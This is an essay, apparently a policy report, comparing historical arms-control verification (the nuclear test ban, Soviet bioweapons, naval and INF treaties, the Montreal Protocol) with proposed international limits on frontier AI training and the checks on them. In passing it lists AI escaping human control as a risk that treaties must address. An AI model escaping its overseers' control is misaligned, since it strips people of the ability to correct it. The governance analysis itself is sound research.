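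A nuclear test ban needed inspectors because seismic signals could raise suspicion but not prove a violation. Scoville pointed out in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article for the CIA, that a government could always say an underground explosion had been an earthquake. Inspectors would have to search the area for fresh tunnels or signs of recent work, and might have to drill hundreds of feet down for a radioactive sample. Scoville still thought the system would deter cheating, because no violator could feel safe from exposure.

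The experts had based their conclusions on one fully contained underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons. In January 1959 the United States reported, based on data from newer tests, that the network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions.

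Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could muffle its signal by a factor of up to 300. A government panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic. The physicist Hans Bethe helped present the theory in Geneva. He recalled that the Soviet scientists seemed stunned, because it "implied that we considered the Russians capable of cheating" on a massive scale. Experiments with conventional explosives supported the principle, but muffling a bomb was hard in practice. An American project to test it with a 100-ton explosion had spent more than its $3.2 million budget by 1965 without starting to dig the cavity.

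According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*, American opponents of a test ban seized on the new data as conclusive proof that nobody could verify one. Much of the data was misleading. Seismologists found a much better way to tell earthquakes from explosions, because earthquakes make far larger waves along the earth's surface. By the early 1970s they estimated that almost no Soviet or Chinese earthquakes were indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody ever built the Geneva network.

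The errors also distorted the bargaining. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning only those underground tests that registered above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted that threshold a month later, but wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and did not accept a quota of inspections. At the site in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union went on to test, the magnitude *m* of an explosion of Y kilotons turned out to be roughly

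*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

so magnitude 4.75 corresponded to 10^0.4, or about 2.5 kilotons. The proposed treaty would have restricted Soviet testing about eight times as tightly as American officials believed.

### Seven inspections or three

For the next three years the governments argued over how many suspicious tremors inspectors could visit on Soviet territory each year. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in 1960 the United States suggested 20 and the Soviet Union three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union was again talking of two or three.

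On the American estimates of the time, the difference mattered. In 1962 researchers expected 10 to 15 unidentified tremors of at least magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there were 12, and the Soviet Union secretly added three tests. If inspectors chose among the 15 at random and always recognised a test site when they saw one, the chance that three inspections would miss all three tests was

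(12 × 11 × 10)/(15 × 14 × 13) ≈ 48 per cent.

Three inspections would have caught the Soviet Union about half the time, and seven would have caught it 88 per cent of the time. But if seismologists had already known how to rule out the 12 earthquakes, three inspections would have been enough to visit every secret test.

Some people at the time did think everything depended on the number of inspections. In the spring of 1963 the Czechoslovak delegate to the disarmament talks called the quota the "main element" and said that settling it would open the way to solving everything else, according to a United Nations record. A Soviet official told the American editor Norman Cousins that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked", because they believed Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had said two or three inspections would be enough. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between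 Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records this complaint only at third hand.

Yet the gap was small enough to bridge. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if both sides agreed on how inspectors would work. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* suggested a way to let the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, keep his limit of three. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote regions with few military secrets. The United States could accept three inspections a year for the whole Soviet Union and ask for two more in the Kuriles alone. Wiesner thought this would deter cheating about as well as a quota of five, but he wasn't sure that the Soviet Union wanted a treaty at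 all.

Khrushchev objected to having any inspectors at all. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". On 15 July 1963 he told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that he would no longer allow even one inspection. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that when he promised the United States had no intention of spying, Khrushchev compared this to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The suspicion had some basis. Burr and Montford note that American officials had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

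A complete ban also faced resistance in Washington. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States needed to test in every environment to keep its superiority. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a complete ban, so settling the quarrel over three or seven inspections a year would probably not have produced one.

The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It provides for no inspectors because each government expected to detect violations from outside. It leaves out underground tests because the United States and Britain still thought that identifying them would require inspections, while the Soviet Union maintained that each country could detect them from outside. Detection doesn't fully explain what the treaty covers, though. It bans tests in outer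 space, even though a Pentagon panel had found in 1962 that they would also be hard to detect. Leaving out underground tests also let both militaries continue developing weapons. The Joint Chiefs made a large underground programme a condition of their support, and over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

The Joint Chiefs also insisted that the United States stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. The country had been badly prepared when the Soviet Union ended the earlier halt in 1961. Before then, American laboratories could not even buy cable for fear of seeming to plan a test. This condition dealt with how to respond to cheating, a question largely missing from the argument over inspections.

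### A ban that nobody inspected

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was giving up biological weapons, without asking for anything in return. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere, and the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

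The Soviet Union was already violating the convention's main provisions when it signed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a large new programme, based on genetic engineering, to between 1969 and 1971. The violation lasted more than 20 years. An organisation called Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian research, ran much of the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) counts about 50 centres that did some or all of their work for the programme. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, testified that the programme had employed more than 60,000 people.

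The first public sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In the 1980s the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but American intelligence had no inside source who could settle the matter. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times as large as British and American intelligence had estimated.

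Even a witness of his rank did not make the Soviet government confess. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) traces the cover-up through internal Soviet documents. The American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990. The next day, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent President Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme, and in August the Soviet foreign minister told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Russian officials have since gone back to denying it.

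Many of the people who ran the Soviet programme thought the United States was cheating too. The former Soviet weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had all attended KGB briefings that said so. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured an American weapons laboratory that was becoming a cancer research centre, and the delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes how American intelligence had encouraged the suspicion in the late 1960s with a deception campaign that falsely implied the United States had a secret biological programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake".

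It is less clear that the leaders believed it. Zilinskas thinks that Soviet intelligence chiefs must have known the Americans had stopped. The programme's main scientific advocate, Yuri Ovchinnikov, had another reason to stress the threat, because he wanted money to help Soviet biology catch up with the West. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon. Inspections in both countries might have made the American threat harder to exaggerate. But the 1972 tour also shows the limits of inspections, because a visit to a closed laboratory can't rule out an open one elsewhere.

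The programme was large, but there is little sign that it gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. Soviet engineers never finished a system for delivering biological weapons by intercontinental missile, and the United States could deter an attack with its nuclear weapons. The late discovery of the programme therefore did little harm to Western security.

### What inspectors could check in AI

Inspectors checking limits on AI would have to examine chips, the work the chips do and the people who run them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The main checks are at very different stages of development, and many of the technologies still need to be built or tested against determined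 attack.

| Check | What it can establish | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Declaring and counting chips** | How much computing a country could do at known sites | Company records and export licences, but no shared international register |
| **Auditing data centres** | Whether declared chips are doing the work their owner reports | Confidential computing on recent Nvidia chips, which cooperative organisations have piloted |
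| **Recording training runs** | How much computation went into a declared model | Reporting rules in some laws, but no records that a rival state could check |
| **Protecting whistleblowers** | That a hidden project may exist, and where to look | Legal protection for some employees, but no international channel |

Counting chips works best when few companies make them. Inspectors can compare the number the factories produced with the number in declared data centres, and ask where the rest went. This gets harder with more suppliers. Nvidia's sales records, for example, cover much less of the Chinese market now that Chinese companies make so many of the chips sold there.

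To check a training run, inspectors would not have to repeat all of it. The developer could keep a detailed record, and inspectors could choose parts at random and run them again on equipment that both sides trusted. If 1 per cent of the record was false and they repeated 300 parts, the chance of finding at least one false part would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

This is a strong check on declared work, but it cannot detect a run the developer never declared. Existing laws require much less. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission then knows that the model exists, but the law gives a foreign government no way to confirm how many operations were used.

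Whistleblowers can expose undeclared work, as Pasechnik did. California's SB 53 bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks. But insiders may take a long time to come forward. Pasechnik defected more than 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. If that were typical, the chance of such a defection in a given year would be about 6 per cent, though one case isn't enough to establish a rate. American AI companies leak much more than Biopreparat did, but a secret state project might not.

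No single check has to be very reliable. In Gan's main example, inspectors need a 32 per cent chance of exposing a cheat within 12 months. Two independent checks with an 18 per cent chance each would be enough, since 1 − 0.82² ≈ 33 per cent. But most of these checks depend on the same complete list of places where large numbers of chips are running, so a site missing from that list would escape several checks at once.

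### Why the checks weaken with time

In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the limit on training runs is 100 times the level at which monitoring begins. If better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that is right at the limit today would drop out of the monitored range when 3ⁿ reached 100, where *n* is the number of years. That would happen after

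*n* = ln 100/ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

Governments could lower the thresholds over time, but each reduction would bring in more universities, small companies and ordinary data centres. Chips already in wide use make this worse, because inspectors would have to track far more owners. The treaty's limits on research would slow improvements in algorithms, but research is harder to monitor than data centres.

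Nuclear tests became easier to detect over time. Every earthquake and explosion gave seismologists more data, and their instruments improved while the tremors from bombs stayed the same. American support for basic seismology also rose, from about $0.7 million a year before 1960 to roughly the $18 million a year that a government panel had recommended, and it paid for a worldwide network of about 125 stations. Governments could likewise fund research on AI verification before they agree on any limits. But the AI work inspectors look for would shrink in the meantime, so their methods would have to improve just to stay as useful as they were.

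### How long there is to respond

Cheating on an AI agreement could leave much less time for a response than cheating on either of the older treaties.

| | What a cheat has to hide | How soon the breach could be decisive | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Underground nuclear tests** | A tremor that other countries can record | Probably years, since a new weapon needs tests, production and deployment | Any nuclear power, by testing again |
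| **Biological weapons** | Laboratories and factories that look civilian, and the people in them | Uncertain, but the Soviet programme ran for 20 years without proving decisive | Nuclear powers, by deterrence |
| **Frontier AI** | Chips, electricity use and staff, in amounts that fall as methods improve | Perhaps within a year, and sooner as compute grows | Mainly the United States and China, if their chips and researchers are ready |

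In the Soviet biological weapons case, 13 years passed between the outbreak at Sverdlovsk and Yeltsin's admission. The countries Gan describes have a year at most. Waiting for the kind of proof that emerged about Biopreparat would make any response far too late, so governments would probably have to act on suspicion.

Acting on suspicion has its own danger, because some alarms will be false. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is cheating in a given year. Monitoring raises an alarm 90 per cent of the time if the rival is cheating and 10 per cent of the time if it is not. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

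(0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 per cent.

If a government restarted its AI programme at every alarm, half the time it would be abandoning an agreement that its rival was keeping. It could avoid many of those mistakes by first asking to inspect the suspected site, but the rival would have to let the inspectors in quickly. Khrushchev and Kennedy never agreed on how such inspections would work, even for the site of a possible earthquake.

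## Which terms have persuaded suspicious parties to sign?

Rivals have sometimes signed limits even though one of them was well ahead. In three such cases, the countries that made concessions got something in return. Japan accepted a smaller navy than Britain or the United States in 1922, the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy more missiles than the Americans did, and poor countries gave up chemicals that rich ones had used for decades.

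### A smaller navy in a safer ocean

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them unfinished, if Britain and Japan also made cuts. The treaty that followed allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of such ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

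Japan's admirals had wanted 70 per cent of the American total, the minimum they thought they needed to defeat an attacking fleet. American codebreakers reading Japan's diplomatic cables learned that Tokyo would settle for 60 per cent, so Hughes held out for that. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted because he thought an open race would leave Japan worse off. The navy was already taking about a third of the government's budget, and American shipyards could build far more than Japan's.

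In return, the United States promised not to strengthen its bases in Guam and the Philippines. American planners assumed that a fleet lost about a tenth of its fighting strength for every thousand miles it sailed from its base. The nearest large base the United States could still develop was in Hawaii, about 5,000 miles from the Philippines. By that rule, an American fleet that set out with a strength of 10 would have arrived with about 5, against Japan's 6. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes the limits on ships and bases together as an attempt to favour the defender in the Pacific.

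Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States kept a fleet equal to Britain's and bigger than Japan's, and it avoided the cost of a race. Battleships were hard to hide, so cheating on them was difficult. Competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited their size but not their number, and Japan built several that exceeded the size limit.

Any signatory could end the treaty for everyone from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, after failing to win equal limits. Many of its officers had always found the ratio humiliating, and its seizure of Manchuria in 1931 had set it against the other two powers. It was also about to lose ground, because Congress had voted in March 1934 to build the American navy up to the treaty limits. Leaving didn't help Japan for long, because it also freed the United States from those limits. In 1940 Congress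 approved expanding the American navy by about 70 per cent, which Japan could not match.

### Missiles in Europe

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was ahead in land-based missiles that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither country have any. The United States had not yet deployed the new missiles it was offering to give up, so the Soviet Union would have dismantled hundreds of weapons in exchange for the United States cancelling a plan. It refused. The Americans began deploying their missiles in late 1983, including the Pershing II, which could hit Soviet territory within minutes. In 1987 Gorbachev agreed to eliminate these missiles on both sides.

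Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union secured the removal of the American Pershing IIs. The United States kept its cruise missiles on ships and aircraft, and Britain and France kept all their nuclear weapons.

Neither country had to disarm first. They had three years to destroy the longer-range missiles, and after 29 months the missiles each still deployed could carry no more than 180 warheads in total. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited declared bases at short notice and were stationed permanently outside one factory in each country. Their job was easier because both countries had to eliminate all of these missiles, so a single one found after the deadline would prove a violation. A few hidden missiles would also have mattered little, since both countries still had thousands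 of other nuclear weapons.

The two governments did not trust each other when they signed. Egel and Vaynman point out that the Soviet Union was still violating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty at the time with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, and did not deal with the problem until 1989.

The INF Treaty's ban was permanent, but the right to inspect ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia replied that the missile's range was below the treaty's minimum of 500 kilometres, and made its own accusations about American launchers in Romania. Neither country could still use the treaty's inspections to settle the matter, though these had covered only declared sites and might have missed a new missile anyway. The United States withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build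 the same kinds of missile.

### Saving the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limited CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Developing countries with low consumption got ten more years and could use more in the meantime.

China and India still stayed out. They had only begun to supply their people with refrigerators, and they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund that would cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes. They gave it $160 million for its first three years and promised $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, so the donors can't decide alone how to spend the money.

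Members also stopped buying the controlled chemicals, and later some products that contained them, from countries outside the agreement, so a country that stayed out could not take over the exports that members were giving up. Simon Goldstein and Salib recommend similar pressure for AI. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade with China to get a mutual slowdown.

The Montreal Protocol is still in force, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Some producers have cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years, and researchers later used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell.

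Those samples could reveal secret production from hundreds of miles away, and nothing can yet do the same for AI training. But the more important difference is that a country had less to gain by cheating on CFCs. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $1 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer, even if no other country made the cuts. Cheap substitutes meant that people could keep their refrigerators, and a factory that carried on in secret made some money but gave its country no power over those that had stopped. The protocol is good evidence that compensation can bring in poorer countries, but it offers little guidance on a weapon or an AI system that might let one country dominate another.

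### What each term can do

| Term | Fear of cheating | Fear of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal ceilings** | Little help, except that a ceiling of zero makes a breach easy to recognise | Strong help if the follower may build up to the ceiling |
| **Unequal cuts to an equal level** | None | Strong help, because the leader gives up more |
| **Compensation** | Some help if a cheat would lose it | Strong help for as long as the leader keeps paying |
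| **Simultaneous steps** | Some help, because a cheat can't wait for the other side to disarm first | Help during the transition, when the follower is weakest |
| **Expiry dates** | None, and they may encourage cheating near the end | Strong help |
| **Exit clauses with notice** | Some help, because the injured side can lawfully respond | Help, if the follower could still catch up after leaving |

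The Baruch Plan lacked simultaneous steps, because the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage.

Compensation depends on the government that provides it. Egel and Vaynman describe the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as an unequal bargain, in which Iran accepted limits in exchange for relief from sanctions. If Iran broke the rules, the sanctions could "snap back", a penalty short of ending the deal. But the United States left in 2018 and restored its own sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

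The danger of an expiry date is that the threat of future punishment loses its force as the date approaches. Take the repeated game between two labs, in which cheating brings an extra point now and a lasting agreement is worth one more point per round than a race. Suppose this is the last round before a vote on renewal, and there is a chance *r* that the members will make the agreement permanent if nobody has cheated. Honesty is then at least as good as cheating when

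*r*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or *r* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

If δ, the weight the labs give the next round, is 0.9, an 11 per cent chance of renewal is enough to keep them from cheating. If δ is 0.6, they need a 67 per cent chance. So an expiry date does little harm among patient rivals who think renewal is possible, provided they would discover any cheating before the vote.

### Deciding when the limits should end

A ban on missiles can last indefinitely, but most people who want limits on AI hope to lift them once the technology is safer. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed earlier agreements on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer, and found that none states what must be achieved for its limits to end. Their exit rules mostly cover countries that want to leave while the limits are still in force.

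Finke considers a cap on the computing power used to train AI, signed by China and the members of NATO. The conditions for ending the cap that are easiest to check are the least informative about the danger. Everyone can tell when a date has passed, but AI may be no safer by then, and developers who expect the cap to lapse can spend the final months preparing to race. Harmful incidents are also fairly easy to count. But a quiet period under the cap would not prove that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident deliberately. Progress in safety research is a more relevant condition. Governments could ask a council of experts to judge it, but they might not accept a council that weighed extinction against unemployment differently than they did.

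Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members had not agreed on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

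A member could also leave after an extraordinary event, with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips to compete. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond before that country had one running. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

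These terms would do a lot to ease a follower's fear of permanent second place, because the limits end unless the members renew them. They would do less for a government that fears cheating, because only a rival that leaves openly gives four months' warning. Five years is also much longer than cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, where it fails after 18.9 months because the growing supply of chips lets a cheat catch up faster. Finke's cap would have the same problem, because it limits the computing power used to train a model but not the number of chips a country owns.

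### Sharing the benefits

A follower may accept second place more readily if the leader shares its gains. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would preserve access to today's AI while stopping dangerous advances, and would offer AI infrastructure to countries that joined. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits reached a substantial fraction of the world economy. Companies could make this promise before any of them knew who would win.

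In principle, sharing could also remove the incentive to cheat. In Gan's main example, a breakout is worth 3.2 because the winner keeps all of a prize worth 4. If it kept only a share *x*, a breakout would be worth

0.8 × (1 + 4*x*) − 0.8,

which falls to 2.5, the value of mutual restraint, when *x* is 78 per cent. A reliable promise to give the loser 22 per cent of the prize would therefore be enough. But the country making good on this promise would be one that had just broken an agreement to win a decisive position, and nobody could force it to pay.

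Benefits are more believable if the leader hands them over during the agreement. The follower can use a model on the leader's computers straight away, but the leader can cut off that access at any time. Chips are harder to take back, which makes them more valuable to the follower and more dangerous to the leader if the agreement collapses. China has seen the United States cut off its supply of advanced chips, so it has reason to prefer benefits it can keep.

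### Plan A

The most ambitious proposal would deliberately let followers catch up. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier. According to Gan, the two countries pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. The group recommends the plan but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it.

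Plan A deals with lock-in by ending the lead. Publishing research should also make cheating less rewarding, because a secret project would have to advance faster than many open ones that could use each other's discoveries. If the agreement broke down, each country could destroy the other's AI chips, for example with built-in switches. The project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

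The leader would give up a great deal. The project argues that the leader would lose less than it thinks, because the winner of a race probably won't be far ahead and probably won't control what it has built. This argument would not persuade a government that expects a safe and lasting victory.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees. The reviewer doubts that governments would put their economies at a rival's mercy without better rules for avoiding the final step, the destruction of both sides' supplies of AI chips. A country that depended less on the chips might gain by triggering it. Experts might also disagree about whether an AI project had become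 dangerous enough to justify that step, whereas radar can detect missiles in flight.

The reviewer also doubts that China would think it needed the deal, since China leads the United States in many other industries and may close the gap in AI. One of the plan's authors replied that an American government worried about being overtaken would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind usually wants one. If that is right, the best time to negotiate may be when neither government is confident of winning. In response to the first objection, the author said that muddling through case by case would still be better than the present situation, and invited the reviewer to suggest something better.

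### Doing the same safety research

Gan proposes a more modest term, under which both countries do the same amount of safety research during a pause and inspectors check that they do. In Gan's simulation, the follower would otherwise learn about safety half as fast as the leader. Matching the leader's effort cuts the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent.

The game between the two countries assumes a higher risk, of 10 per cent, when both pause. Gan applies the same 32 per cent reduction to it, which gives 6.8 per cent. Mutual restraint is then worth

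(1 − 0.068) × 3 − 0.2 ≈ 2.6,

instead of 2.5, while a breakout is still worth 3.2. Cheating becomes a little less tempting, and both countries will pay a little more for inspection. They can now cope with a response window of 5.4 months instead of 6.9, so cooperation can last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

The extra time disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent. It could also shrink if the research helped the follower advance. Gan assumes it wouldn't, but some methods developed to make AI safer have also made it more useful. This term also leaves the gap between the two countries unchanged, so it offers nothing to a follower that fears permanent second place. Even with matched research, cooperation in the example would end well before the five years that Finke recommends and Plan A's pause requires.

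### What governments have agreed on AI

Finke's expiry rules, Plan A, Gan's safety term and the treaty by Scher and colleagues are only proposals. So far the American and Chinese governments have agreed mostly to talk. Their leaders decided in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. In September they added the channel for reporting incidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

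President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Scott Bessent had narrower aims for the next meeting, in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could help them agree on how dangerous a model is, but it would not limit what either country builds.

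When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The two governments have not announced a ceiling on training, a schedule of cuts or a fund. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.
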